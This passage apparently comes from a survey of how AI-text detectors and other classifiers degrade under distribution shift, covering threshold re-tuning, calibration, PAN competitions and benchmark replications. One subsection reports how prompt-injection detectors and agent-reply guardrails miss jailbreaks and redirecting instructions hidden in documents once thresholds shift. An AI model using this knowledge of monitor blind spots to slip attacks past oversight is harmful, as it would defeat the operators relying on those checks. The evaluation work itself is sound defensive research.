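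The researchers also tested a reset threshold on four more datasets, whose machine text came from GPT-4. Average recall rose from 75.8% to 86.5%. If this was the same averaged threshold, as the paper's wording suggests, it corrected an error shared by many sources beyond the ten used to set it.

Resetting the threshold did not help with every shift. After a program had paraphrased these texts, the reset lowered average recall from 66.9% to 62.9%. The FPR fell from 48% to 11%, but the TPR fell from 82% to 37%. The test counts paraphrased human texts as machine-written, which is debatable and may account for some of the misses.

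### The same domains at a strict false-positive rate

When Shen and colleagues left out each MAGE domain in turn, their RoBERTa detector had an average AUROC of 0.934, much like Longformer's. Its average TPR was 58.8% at 1% FPR. This seems to conflict with their finding that 60.4% of the human texts had an output of at least 0.95, which means a threshold of 0.95 would give an FPR of about 60%.

The two results are compatible because they use different thresholds. For each left-out domain, Shen and colleagues used the test texts to choose the threshold that flagged the most texts without exceeding an FPR of 1%. Each domain had at most 500 human test texts, so at most five could score above the threshold. When most human texts in a domain have outputs above 0.95, the threshold must lie very close to 1, where the outputs look almost identical but their order is still informative. The 58.8% was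 measured after this re-tuning, which requires labelled texts from the new domain.

The published figures imply that a threshold of 0.95 would also have flagged at least 96% of the machine texts. At its original threshold, Longformer flagged 62% of human texts and 99% of machine texts, so two language models failed in the same way.

On familiar domains, Shen and colleagues' detector had a TPR of 80.1% at 1% FPR. The ranking loss is therefore about 21 points. This may be an underestimate, because the figure for familiar domains uses one threshold for all domains, while each left-out domain gets its own. The losses varied widely, with a TPR of 86.6% on CMV but 27.4% on XSum, a collection of news articles. A higher AUROC did not always mean a higher TPR. Stories from a Reddit writing forum had a higher AUROC than scientific abstracts (0.971 against 0.953) but a lower TPR (55.2% against 72.0%).

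Shen and colleagues then checked whether any other rule based on the same score could do better. They divided the scores into bins and used the test labels to rank the bins by how much more common machine text was than human text. Unlike a threshold, this rule can flag a middle range of scores without flagging the highest ones. It reached a TPR of 57.7%, slightly below the threshold's, probably because binning discards the order of scores within each bin. Applying the same method jointly to the scores of two detectors, the original and one adapted to the new domain, reached 76.1%, because the second detector added information that the first score doesn't contain.

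#### From one benchmark to another

Changing the benchmark is a harder test than changing the domain, because the generating models and the collection method can change too. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on each of four benchmarks and tested each one on all four. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains other academic writing, and MAGE and MIRAGE contain several kinds of text. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the TPR at 1% FPR.

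| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000, 99.9% | 0.533, 3.4% | 0.785, 34.0% | 0.752, 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931, 52.9% | 0.982, 80.1% | 0.718, 3.8% | 0.787, 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949, 83.2% | 0.551, 3.5% | 0.997, 92.4% | 0.828, 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995, 89.1% | 0.605, 11.9% | 0.920, 4.2% | 0.976, 78.4% |

These TPRs use the same measure, so their thresholds were presumably re-tuned too, and the low ones reflect ranking loss. The IntelLabs detector ranked MAGE texts little better than chance, so no threshold could make it useful there. The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but a TPR of only 4.2%. The idealised detector in the last row of the first table has almost the same AUROC but a TPR of 37%. A small group of human texts with very high scores would explain the difference, because it would barely affect the AUROC but would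 push the 1% threshold above the scores of most machine texts.

Transfer also depended on direction. Training on MAGE gave an AUROC of 0.931 on IntelLabs, but training on IntelLabs gave only 0.533 on MAGE. More varied training data may help explain this, but it doesn't guarantee transfer. When Shen and colleagues trained on the three other benchmarks pooled together and tested on FAID, the best AUROC was 0.828, lower than when they trained on MIRAGE alone.

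#### Ten labelled texts per class

Reducing a ranking loss requires changing the scores. Shen and colleagues did this with ten human and ten machine texts from each new domain, using a method with two ingredients:

- They froze RoBERTa's weights and inserted a small set of trainable ones, equal to about 0.7% of the model.
- They treated each training domain as a practice task, and searched for starting values from which three small updates on ten texts per class would give a good detector for that domain. They then made the same three updates with texts from the left-out domain.

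The average TPR at 1% FPR on MAGE's left-out domains rose from 58.8% to 62.5%. It rose from 55.2% to 73.8% on the writing-forum stories but fell from 66.2% to 48.4% on ELI5, a collection of answers from Reddit. Combining the adapted and original detectors gave the 69.0% mentioned earlier. Shen and colleagues say the combination improved on the original in all ten domains, which is true of AUROC, but the TPR improved in only nine and fell slightly on ELI5.

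The labelled texts may not have caused the gain. When Shen and colleagues moved from MAGE to HC3, increasing the number of texts per class from 5 to 50 made almost no difference to the adapted detector. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from the starting values, but they didn't try a version with no updates, which would test this directly. On HC3, adaptation alone lowered the average TPR from 89.6% to 86.0%.

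Ten human texts are also too few to set a threshold for a 1% FPR. Even a threshold at the highest of ten human scores would have a true FPR of 9% on average. The 62.5% therefore relies on twenty labelled texts from the new domain to adapt the scores and up to 500 human test texts from that domain to set the threshold.

More labelled data can raise accuracy much further. FAID includes a test set with essays from IELTS, an English exam that its training set doesn't cover. A RoBERTa classifier sorted these essays into human, machine and mixed texts with 72.7% accuracy, which rose to 91.5% after further training on the labelled validation texts released with the test set.

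### What different kinds of re-tuning require

| Re-tuning with | Labels needed from the new source | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Errors if the user keeps the old threshold |
| Benign texts | Benign texts only, at least 299 for a reliable 1% FPR | Errors after a correction that an operator could make |
| A few labelled texts | A handful, often from both classes | Errors after a rough correction |
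| Test labels | The labels of the test texts themselves | How well the scores rank, close to an upper limit for any threshold |

#### Keeping the old threshold

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) trained several detectors on HC3 PLUS, a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, chose the threshold with the highest average recall on validation texts, and applied it unchanged to other datasets. The best detector combined DeBERTa, a language model, with 30 measures of style such as readability. Its average recall was 99.6% on new questions and answers from HC3 PLUS, 86.0% on M4, which covers five domains and eight generating models, and 71.9% on AI-text-detection-pile, another large collection. It flagged 44% of the human texts in AI-text-detection-pile.

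A rough calculation indicates how much of such a drop re-tuning could repair. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the highest average recall that any threshold can reach is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

| Detector and test | AUROC | Average recall, old threshold | Rough maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, left-out MAGE domains | 0.93 | 68.4% | 85% |
| DeBERTa with style measures, M4 | 0.944 | 86.0% | 87% |
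| DeBERTa with style measures, AI-text-detection-pile | 0.815 | 71.9% | 74% |

Real scores aren't exactly normal, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the rows is large. The Longformer detector had a badly placed threshold, while the DeBERTa detector already had a threshold close to the best single choice, and most of its loss came from ranking.

A single AUROC for a mixed collection can still hide threshold losses within its parts. The same researchers tested a plain RoBERTa detector on M4. At one fixed threshold, it flagged 52% of the human texts from Wikipedia and none of those from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. One new threshold for all of M4 would be a compromise between the two domains. Separate thresholds for each domain, as in *RAID*, might improve results on both, but only if the user knows the domain of each text.

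*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) proves a related limit for groups of writers. Fixing the share of machine text that a detector must catch also fixes the threshold, and therefore the FPR for every group. Suppose one group's human texts score half a standard deviation higher than another's. At a threshold of 2.33, the idealised detector has an FPR of 3.4% for the first group and 1% for the second. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, but equalising them without losing detections requires information other than the score. The proof depends on several assumptions about how the detector's scores arise, and it doesn't cover separate thresholds for each group.

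The size of the threshold loss also depends on the detector. Tang and colleagues set thresholds for eight detectors using the same 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts. The FPRs were between 4.75% and 5.00% on those texts, but ranged from 3.87% to 30.20% on DetectRL-X. Their main comparison sets thresholds on the test texts, so it doesn't show these differences.

A threshold that produced no false positives during calibration can still produce them on new data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines guardrails that flag an AI agent's replies by their similarity to other text. For each of two models, the calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies. On new harmless replies, with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 for one model and 69 of 192 for the other. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the increase, because if the calibration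 replies were independent, zero flags in 192 would limit the true false positive rate to about 1.6% with 95% confidence. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced the number of real cases caught from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

#### Re-tuning with benign texts

Operators can often collect benign texts more easily than target texts. *Confidently Wrong* tests the effect of re-tuning prompt-injection detectors' thresholds on benign texts alone. For each detector, it compares a frozen threshold, set for 1% FPR on 399 benign prompts from deepset, with one re-tuned to the same rate on benign texts from the new source. Before the shift, ProtectAI-v2 caught 45.2% of deepset's attacks and the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt-Guard-2 caught 46.8%.

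| Detector | New attacks | AUROC | FPR, old threshold | TPR, old threshold | TPR, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Jailbreaks | 0.986 | 1.3% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Harmful text inserted in documents | 0.894 | 14.5% | 78.3% | 31.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Instructions in documents that redirect the model | 0.625 | 14.5% | 30.7% | 4.0% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Instructions in documents that redirect the model | 0.424 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 0.7% |

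On harmful text in documents, Prompt-Guard-2 had a higher TPR than before the shift, but its FPR had also risen, from 1% to 14.5%. At an equal FPR, its TPR had fallen by 15 points. There were only 60 attacks of this type, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Sampling error in the threshold is a less likely cause of the higher FPR, because with 399 independent benign prompts the true rate would rarely be much above 2%.

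For the redirecting instructions, ProtectAI-v2's AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to rank benign documents above attacks. With its threshold re-tuned to restore a 1% FPR, it detected almost no attacks. *CrisisFake* (2026) found a similar problem in detectors of machine-written messages about disasters. One of them, OSM-Det, flagged 39.0% of machine texts and 37.8% of human texts at its original threshold. With a stricter threshold calibrated on disaster messages, these rates fell to 10.4% and 6.7%.

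The choice of benign texts used to set the threshold can also determine the result. Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of the harmful text in documents with a threshold set on deepset, 15% with one set on the benign part of a jailbreak collection, and none with one set on NotInject, whose harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks. The classifier's scores were the same in all three cases. Tehabsim and colleagues raise a similar concern about thresholds set on curated prompts and then applied to chat traffic.

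*Confidently Wrong* compares these detectors with a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by asking it whether a text contains a prompt injection. At its old threshold, this model caught 68.8% of the deepset attacks but only 19.5% of the redirecting instructions, with an FPR of 0.1% and an AUROC of 0.909. The paper's conclusion that this is purely a failure of the threshold is too strong, because it doesn't report a re-tuned TPR for this model, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a high TPR at a low FPR. An idealised detector with an AUROC of 0.909 catches only about 33% of target texts at 1% FPR. Qwen might do better, since it caught 69% of the deepset attacks when the same kind of estimate gave 56%, but much of the drop could still be ranking loss.

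An operator can't detect a ranking loss from benign texts alone. If the idealised detector's target mean falls to 1.5, an operator who checks only benign texts will find the expected 1% FPR and see no reason to act, although the TPR has fallen from 75% to 20%. To detect the drop, the operator needs labelled target texts from the new source.

#### Making do with a few labels

A handful of labelled texts can set the threshold more accurately if the operator assumes the shift moves all scores by the same amount, because only the average movement then has to be estimated, not the rare high scores. Suppose both means of the idealised detector have risen by 1. The average of ten benign scores would typically be off by about 0.32, so moving the threshold by the estimated shift would give an FPR between about 0.4% and 2.2%. That is much closer to 1% than the 9% from setting the threshold at the highest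 of ten scores.

The weakness of this method is that it assumes the standard deviation of the benign scores stays at 1. If it rises to 1.3, even a perfect estimate of the average gives an FPR of 3.7%. Ten texts would be too few to check reliably whether it has changed.

### Probability calibration after a shift

Some systems use a detector's output as a probability, for example to send uncertain texts to a human reviewer. A shift can make that probability wrong even if the detector's TPR and FPR haven't changed. Suppose half of the original texts belong to the target class, as do 90% of those with an output of 0.9. The odds that a text with that output belongs to the class are then 9 to 1. If target texts make up only 1% of the new texts and nothing else changes, the odds are 99 times lower, at 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. An operator who knows the new class proportions can correct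 for this exactly.

Other shifts have no such simple correction. One option is isotonic regression, which Goehausen and Sousa use to fit a non-decreasing function from outputs to observed frequencies. After a shift, the fit would need labelled texts from the new source. It would also not remove the ranking loss, because it never reverses the order of two scores.

Researchers often measure probability calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort texts into bins by output, find the gap in each bin between the average output and the true share of target texts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts. This error can be low even when a detector misses most attacks. On the harmful text in documents, Prompt-Guard-2 had an error of only 0.062. The test set held 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so a detector that output 0 for every text would have caught no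 attacks and had an error of 0.072.

*Confidently Wrong* therefore also computes the error over attacks alone, which was 0.907 in this case. This exposes the problem but doesn't test calibration in the usual sense, because a detector that gave every text a 7% probability of being an attack, matching the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated and still have an attack-only error of 0.93. The TPR at a stated FPR shows the failure more directly.

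The paper also reports the average confidence with which detectors classified missed attacks as safe, which was at least 0.99 throughout. Low thresholds explain part of this. With a threshold of 0.004, any missed attack must have an output below 0.004, so the confidence that it is safe must be above 0.996. The paper includes this caveat, but also reports that outputs on missed attacks were typically well below the threshold. A reviewer who saw only texts with outputs near 0.5 would not see these attacks. The same would happen with Shen and colleagues' detector, which gave only 0.6% of texts from unseen domains an output between 0.05 and 0.95.

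### Figures to report together

An honest report of a shift gives these figures side by side:

- The TPR at the target FPR before the shift.
- The realised FPR and the TPR at the old threshold after the shift.
- The TPR after re-tuning to the target FPR on the new texts, with the number and kind of labelled texts used.
- The AUROC before and after, as a supplement.

The first two show what happens to a user who changes nothing, and the first and third give the ranking loss. Reporting the TPR at the old threshold without the FPR can make a worse detector look better, as with Prompt-Guard-2. Reporting only the re-tuned TPR hides the threshold loss. A reader who saw only the 58.8% TPR at 1% FPR would not know that the same detector confidently flagged most human texts.

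*IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI ideas in long documents, follows much of this practice. It sets its threshold on 80,000 human documents, 10,000 in each format, and reports the realised FPR in every evaluation that includes human texts. It sets thresholds only for target FPRs that give at least 25 expected false positives among the calibration texts, so the lowest target for a single format is 0.25%. With 25 expected false positives, the true FPR is typically within about 20% of the target if the documents are independent.

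Goehausen and Sousa check how well one threshold suits many sources. They find the threshold each source would need to reach the same FPR and report how far these thresholds spread around the common one. When they compare their detector with competitors, they re-tune its threshold on the test prompts to match each competitor's published FPR. They acknowledge that this slightly overstates their detector's results, because they use the same prompts to choose the threshold and to measure performance.

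## Competitions with transformations hidden from the entrants

In many of the experiments so far, the researchers who designed a detector also knew what shift they would test it on, as David and colleagues did when they redesigned their probe to withstand typos. In a blind competition, the organisers decide how to alter the test texts, and the entrants train their detectors and set their thresholds without being told, so they can only guess which transformations to prepare for.

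### How organisers keep a test blind

PAN, a workshop series on writing style and text forensics, has run a yearly competition called Voight-Kampff for detectors of machine-written text since 2024. Entrants submit a program instead of a list of answers (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). They package the detector with everything it needs to run, and the organisers run it on test texts that the entrants have never seen.

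The rules in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) also bar the program from contacting outside systems and require it to judge each text without using the others. A program that could compare all the test texts might adjust its threshold to suit their scores, and the test would then no longer measure performance at a fixed threshold.

PAN ran a second task in 2025 with weaker safeguards. Entrants sorted texts into six classes, ranging from fully human-written to machine-written and then edited by a human. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe its two phases in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN*. In the first, a public leaderboard showed each team's best score on a development set. Teams had the labels for this set and could submit as often as they liked. These conditions encourage the adaptive overfitting that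 Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to prevent. In the second phase, teams had about a week to label new texts. They could submit several times but received no feedback, and only the last submission counted.

The organisers' RoBERTa baseline had an average recall over the six classes of 68.7% on the development set and 48.3% on the test set. The entry described in *Unibuc* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025) fell from 75.0% to 44.3%, from six points above the baseline to four below it. A change in class proportions can't explain either fall, because average recall gives every class equal weight.

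Most of the baseline's fall probably comes from the distribution shift, since the organisers trained it with one fixed configuration and used the development set only to pick among three stages of training. The other ten points that Marchitan and colleagues lost could come from tuning or from a design that generalises less well to new sources. The design is the more likely cause, because they tuned on part of the training data and kept the development set for testing. Their development recall rose by 14 points, to 89.0%, when they removed the texts from one dataset, which they chose after seeing that their model did worst on it.

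Entrants who submit answers instead of software can also make clerical mistakes. Four teams numbered their answers wrongly. One of them had an official recall of 32.9%, but its system reached 60.6% after the organisers corrected the numbering.

### PAN 2024: choosing the human text from a pair

In the first edition of the main task, each test case contained one human text and one machine text, and the detector had to pick the human one. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) report the results in an overview with the same title as the 2025 one. For training, they released 1,087 news articles from 2021 and versions of them written by 13 language models.

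The organisers kept another 272 articles for the test and altered copies of the test pairs in ways they hadn't announced. They replaced characters with look-alikes, cut texts to 35 words, had models write in German or paraphrase the original article, changed the decoding strategy, and paired texts on different topics. They scored each of the 30 entries by averaging five measures over 70 test sets and subtracting half a standard deviation to penalise uneven performance.

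| System | Main collection | All test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tavan and Najafi, two language models combined with Binoculars | 0.995 (1st) | 0.924 (1st) |
| Valdez-Valenzuela and Gómez-Adorno, a neural network on word graphs | 0.985 (2nd) | 0.727 (14th) |
| Lorenz and colleagues, word-frequency classifiers | 0.946 (9th) | 0.886 (3rd) |
| Binoculars, the best baseline | 0.928 | 0.741 |

The main collection contains the new articles without most of the alterations, although it includes some German texts. The two rankings have a Kendall correlation of 0.661. If no scores are tied, about 83% of pairs of systems kept their order and 17% swapped. A ranking on ordinary test texts was therefore a useful but unreliable guide to performance on altered ones.

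The drop from second to fourteenth place may understate how badly this entry did. It and two others crashed on the 35-word texts because their developers had assumed a minimum length. Bevendorff and colleagues filled in the missing scores with the other systems' average, but anyone using these systems in practice would have had no result for those texts.

Using pairs also made the task easier. Most entries scored the two texts separately and compared the scores. If a shift raises both scores equally, the comparison still gives the right answer, but a fixed threshold in deployment would flag many more human texts. The 2024 results therefore provide little evidence about threshold loss.

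### PAN 2025: judging one text at a time

The 2025 edition removed this advantage by giving detectors single texts. Entrants trained on 23,707 essays, news articles and passages of nineteenth-century fiction, and had another 3,589 for validation. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) described the texts as "potentially obfuscated", so entrants knew that the test might contain altered texts, but not what the alterations were.

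Bevendorff and colleagues withheld three kinds of machine text from the training and validation data:

- Texts from OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini models.
- Texts altered in seven ways. Five used prompts that asked for an unusual style or added distracting material, one made a model's word choices more random, and one used an automatic paraphraser.
- Texts from the ELOQUENT lab, a parallel competition whose entrants try to produce machine text that PAN's detectors mistake for human writing.

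#### Scores and the simple baseline

Every detector gave each text a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning "undecided". The organisers averaged five measures:

- The AUROC.
- One minus the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the detector's score and the correct label (0 or 1).
- C@1, a form of accuracy that gives partial credit for undecided texts.
- F1.
- F0.5u, which puts more weight on avoiding false positives than F1 does and counts undecided texts as misses.

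They computed this average for each part of the test set and then averaged over the parts. Every metric except the AUROC depends on where the scores lie relative to 0.5, so a badly placed threshold lowers the result.

The winning entry, by Macko, scored 0.989, with a false positive rate of 0.6% and a miss rate of 1.8%. The second-best entry scored 0.929, and the strongest baseline, a linear classifier based on the frequencies of 1,000 words and short phrases, scored 0.922. Bevendorff and colleagues count eight of the 24 entries as better than this baseline, but the eighth matches it on every published figure, so it may be a copy.

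Because the ranking doesn't use the FPR directly, one entry flagged every human text and still scored 0.870, above the Binoculars baseline's 0.863. Machine texts outnumbered human ones by more than two to one, so flagging everything gave a high accuracy and F1. With an AUROC of 0.864, the entry ranked texts fairly well and mainly needed a different threshold.

#### From validation to the final test

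The table compares average scores on the validation set and the final test. The baselines' validation scores come from PAN's 2026 page, where the number of texts matches that of the 2025 validation set.

| System | Validation | Final test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchitan and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.916 | −0.079 |
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.978 | 0.922 | −0.056 |
| Binoculars baseline | 0.877 | 0.863 | −0.014 |
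| Compression baseline | 0.786 | 0.790 | +0.004 |

Marchitan and colleagues beat the word-frequency baseline in validation but finished slightly behind it in the final test. Their average validation score of 0.995 came from an ensemble. The organisers don't specify which of the team's systems they ranked, but every system for which the team reports this average scored at least 0.992 in validation. In the final test, the ranked system wrongly flagged only 1.1% of human texts but missed 14.2% of machine texts.

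The scores of the two systems that learned from labelled texts fell the most, while those of Binoculars and the compression method, which learn only a threshold from such texts, hardly changed. One would expect this if the trained systems had relied partly on features of the training collection. But the comparison isn't exact, because the final score, unlike the validation score, gives small, difficult parts of the test set the same weight as large, easy ones. The organisers' description also suggests that the word-frequency baseline took its vocabulary from the validation texts, which would make its validation score slightly too high.

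#### Which hidden changes caused the errors

The withheld models were not especially hard to detect, although the organisers had expected o1 to be, based on their earlier study. They suggest that similar models in the training data may have helped, or that 300 texts were too few. Paraphrasing and some style prompts caused many more misses. Macko's detector missed 42% of the paraphrased texts, while the other six alterations didn't affect it. The paraphraser often produced garbled text, so the 42% may not apply to readable paraphrases.

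The most damaging alterations caused a higher miss rate among the ten best systems than across all systems, which Bevendorff and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. Differences in thresholds could produce the same pattern. Several lower-ranked systems flagged most or all human texts, and a detector that flags nearly everything misses few machine texts, however they are altered. Comparing the systems at equal false positive rates would show whether the leading ones had overfitted.

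The ELOQUENT texts included changes that PAN's organisers hadn't designed. In 2024, none of these submissions was harder to detect than the organisers' own altered texts. In 2025, PAN's detectors misclassified between 8% and 63% of the texts, depending on the submission.

The same part of the test contained 22 human texts, on which the average FPR was 15%. The most plausible explanation in the overview is the change of topic. Another passage attributes the 15% entirely to two texts, an extract from a treaty and an introduction to language models, but even if every detector had flagged both, they would account for an FPR of only 9%. An error in scoring the ELOQUENT texts made every system look much worse in the first published results. Entrants in a blind test can't easily spot such errors, because they don't have the labels.

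#### Why the winner did better

Macko fine-tuned a language model with 14 billion parameters and replaced some characters in the training texts with look-alikes. He chose between versions of the detector using 2,000 texts from 18 other detection datasets, in seven languages. Choosing a version this way is sensible when the test data is likely to differ from the training data, and it doesn't use any test labels. In their overview, Bevendorff and colleagues credit the character replacement and the way he chose a version for the detector's result. However, the model's size could also explain the result, since most other entries used much smaller models and the overview doesn't compare versions of the detector with and without each step.

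### PAN 2026: new surprises from familiar genres

For 2026, PAN had language models imitate specific human authors and announced "several surprises such as new models or unknown obfuscations". The test texts would still come from the same domain as the training texts.

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes one entrant's system, which combines a fine-tuned language model, 44 measures of style, and word frequencies. It scored 0.891 on the 2026 test and 0.979 on the 2025 test, and finished seventh by average score. The gap suggests that the 2026 test was harder for this system, but it doesn't show which hidden change was responsible or whether other systems had the same difficulty. The test's genres were also in the training data, so the result can't confirm, as Condrey says it does, that the chosen features transfer across genres.

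Condrey submitted 11 configurations built from the same trained components. If the columns of the results table follow PAN's usual order, one had an AUROC of 0.880 but a C@1 of only 0.475, while the best had an AUROC of 0.891 and a C@1 of 0.853. The two ranked texts about equally well, so the difference in C@1 probably came from where their scores lay relative to 0.5. Reporting the best of 11 configurations also reintroduces some selection on the test set, although chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

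Condrey entered another PAN task, in which detectors had to tell whether a human or an AI system had written a worked solution. All the training solutions were mathematical, but 84% of the test solutions came from other subjects. A classifier based on 30 features scored an F1 of 0.886 in validation and 0.690 in the test. One of Condrey's candidate features was a heading that a particular model puts before its final answer. It appeared in 93.6% of the training solutions but none of the test solutions, so no validation set drawn from the training data could have exposed this shortcut.

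Condrey goes further and argues that validation and test scores were inversely related on a companion task, which asked whether an AI system's reasoning was safe. The published scores contradict this. Of the four methods with both scores, the two that did best in validation also did best in the test, although in the opposite order. Validation greatly overstated their performance, as their scores fell by 0.29 and 0.39 in the test.

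### The RAID contest: transformations known in advance

Dugan and colleagues describe a 2025 contest on RAID that also kept its test labels hidden, but its training data included every type of transformation in the test. Several teams missed less than 1% of machine texts, while the median team in PAN's main task that year missed about 13%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because RAID's scoring sets a new threshold for each domain, while PAN uses the entrants' own thresholds.

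The RAID result is useful to an operator who can list the transformations that will occur. It provides little evidence about transformations missing from that list, such as the look-alike characters that caused Mady and colleagues' detector to fail when its training data lacked them.

### Limits of blind competitions

A large blind test may still contain few transformations. Most of PAN's 70 test sets in 2024 came from applying the same few conditions to different models' output. In 2025, Macko's detector handled six of the organisers' seven alterations. If these were independent draws from a pool of possible alterations, the detector could still fail on up to 52% of the pool, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is probably greater, because two of the seven were variants of the same prompt.

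Entrants also learn from earlier editions. Valdez-Valenzuela's 2024 entry dropped to fourteenth place on the altered texts. The 2025 entry was trained on three of the hidden changes from 2024 (shortened texts, replaced characters and paraphrases) and came second. Macko's training on look-alike characters likewise prepared his detector for one of the 2025 ELOQUENT submissions. This is a good way to improve detectors, but it means that organisers can be sure a transformation is unfamiliar only in the first edition that uses it.

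The organisers' choices also affect who wins. A bank that screens customer emails has little reason to care about nineteenth-century fiction, and a school may want false positives to count for far more than they do in PAN's average. Weighting every part of the test set equally is reasonable for a competition, but equal weights don't reflect how often each kind of text occurs in practice.

In 2024, neither side could see the other's work. The ELOQUENT entrants worked at the same time as PAN's, so they had no finished detectors to test their texts against. An adversary who can query a detector and adapt to its responses poses a harder test than any of these competitions.

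## New test sets and the search for overfitting

Entrants in a blind competition cannot tune on the test labels, but most published benchmarks stay in use for years, and researchers compare each new classifier with earlier scores on the same test texts. Dwork and colleagues' experiment on random data showed that such reuse can greatly inflate scores. To check whether this happens in practice, researchers build a new test set using the original procedure and score the old models on it.

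### How a replication separates overfitting from shift

The design comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image collections. They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

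Any such drop has three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

- The adaptivity gap is the old score minus the model's true accuracy on the old distribution. Adaptive overfitting makes it positive.
- The distribution gap is the model's true accuracy on the old distribution minus its true accuracy on the new one. Even a careful copy of the recipe can change the distribution a little.
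- The sampling error is the true accuracy on the new distribution minus the new score. With 10,000 new images, it is at most about one point either way at 95% confidence.

Recht and colleagues compared models from a decade of research because one model's drop in accuracy isn't enough to separate the effect of adaptivity from that of the distribution. The designers of later models had seen more results on the old test set, so their models had more opportunity to overfit to it. Suppose an early model scores 80% on the old test and a late one 90%. Scores of 74% and 86% on the new test would suggest a shift that affects both. Scores of 79% and 81% would suggest that most of the apparent progress was specific to the old test images.

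The results resembled the shift pattern. The order of the models hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the originals. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' accuracies nearly matched those on the original ImageNet test set.

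A model near 100% accuracy has less room to fall, so a slope above 1 doesn't by itself show that later models were more robust. Converting each accuracy a to Φ⁻¹(a), the point below which a share a of a standard normal distribution lies, allows for this. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and one of the weakest from 85.6% to 73.1%. On the converted scale, both fell by 0.45. The later, more accurate model was therefore no more robust than the earlier one, but it also didn't fall further, as it would have if it had overfitted more.

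This comparison can't exclude overfitting that inflated every model's score by a similar amount, because the order of the models would survive that too.

### Four new test sets for question answering

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) applied the design to text in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They chose SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. The F1 score here measures the word overlap between the marked answer and a reference answer. SQuAD isn't a detection task, but it is a good test for adaptive overfitting because its public leaderboard had attracted intense competition for almost four years.

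Miller and colleagues built a matched test set by sampling 48 new articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's designers had used, taking the text as it stood around the dataset's publication in 2016. Crowdworkers then wrote and answered questions under nearly the same instructions as before. Miller and colleagues repeated the procedure with newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and used all four sets to score over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

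| New test set | Average drop of the models, F1 points | New points per old point | Human drop, F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (matched) | 1.5 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.36 | 3.0 |

The matched set and the other three differ only in the source of their passages. On average, the change from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews therefore accounts for about 16 of the 17.4 points, and adaptive overfitting to the old test set accounts for at most 1.5. A test on a left-out dataset can't separate these two effects.

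Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, although the slope of 0.92 on the matched set means that better models lost slightly more, as would be expected from overfitting. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while a much weaker one fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. However, the human score also fell, from 95.1 to 92.4, even though the human readers had never tuned anything on the old test set. Slightly harder questions or less consistent reference answers would explain why people and the best models lost about the same amount. A small adaptivity gap could still account for part of the 1.5-point drop.

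Results on SQuAD also happened to show that such comparisons can detect cheating or carelessness. The benchmark has a hidden test set and a public development set, which researchers use heavily for choosing models. Nearly all models scored about the same on both. Three did much better on the development set than expected from their test scores, and their developers had trained them on it.

Miller and colleagues tested whether the large drops occurred because the new questions were harder. They compared answer types, the difference in grammar between question and answer, and the reasoning required. For each property, they calculated what score a model would get if only the mix of questions changed. Each calculation explained at most a small part of the drop. Human scores also suggest that difficulty explains little of it, since people lost only about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon.

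Good performance on one new source didn't guarantee good performance on another. BERT lost 2.1 points on the newspaper articles but 11.9 on the Amazon reviews. Training on more data helped only sometimes. Of several models trained on six question-answering datasets, the best scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, but many were no more robust than expected from their SQuAD scores.

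### Name recognition after 24 years

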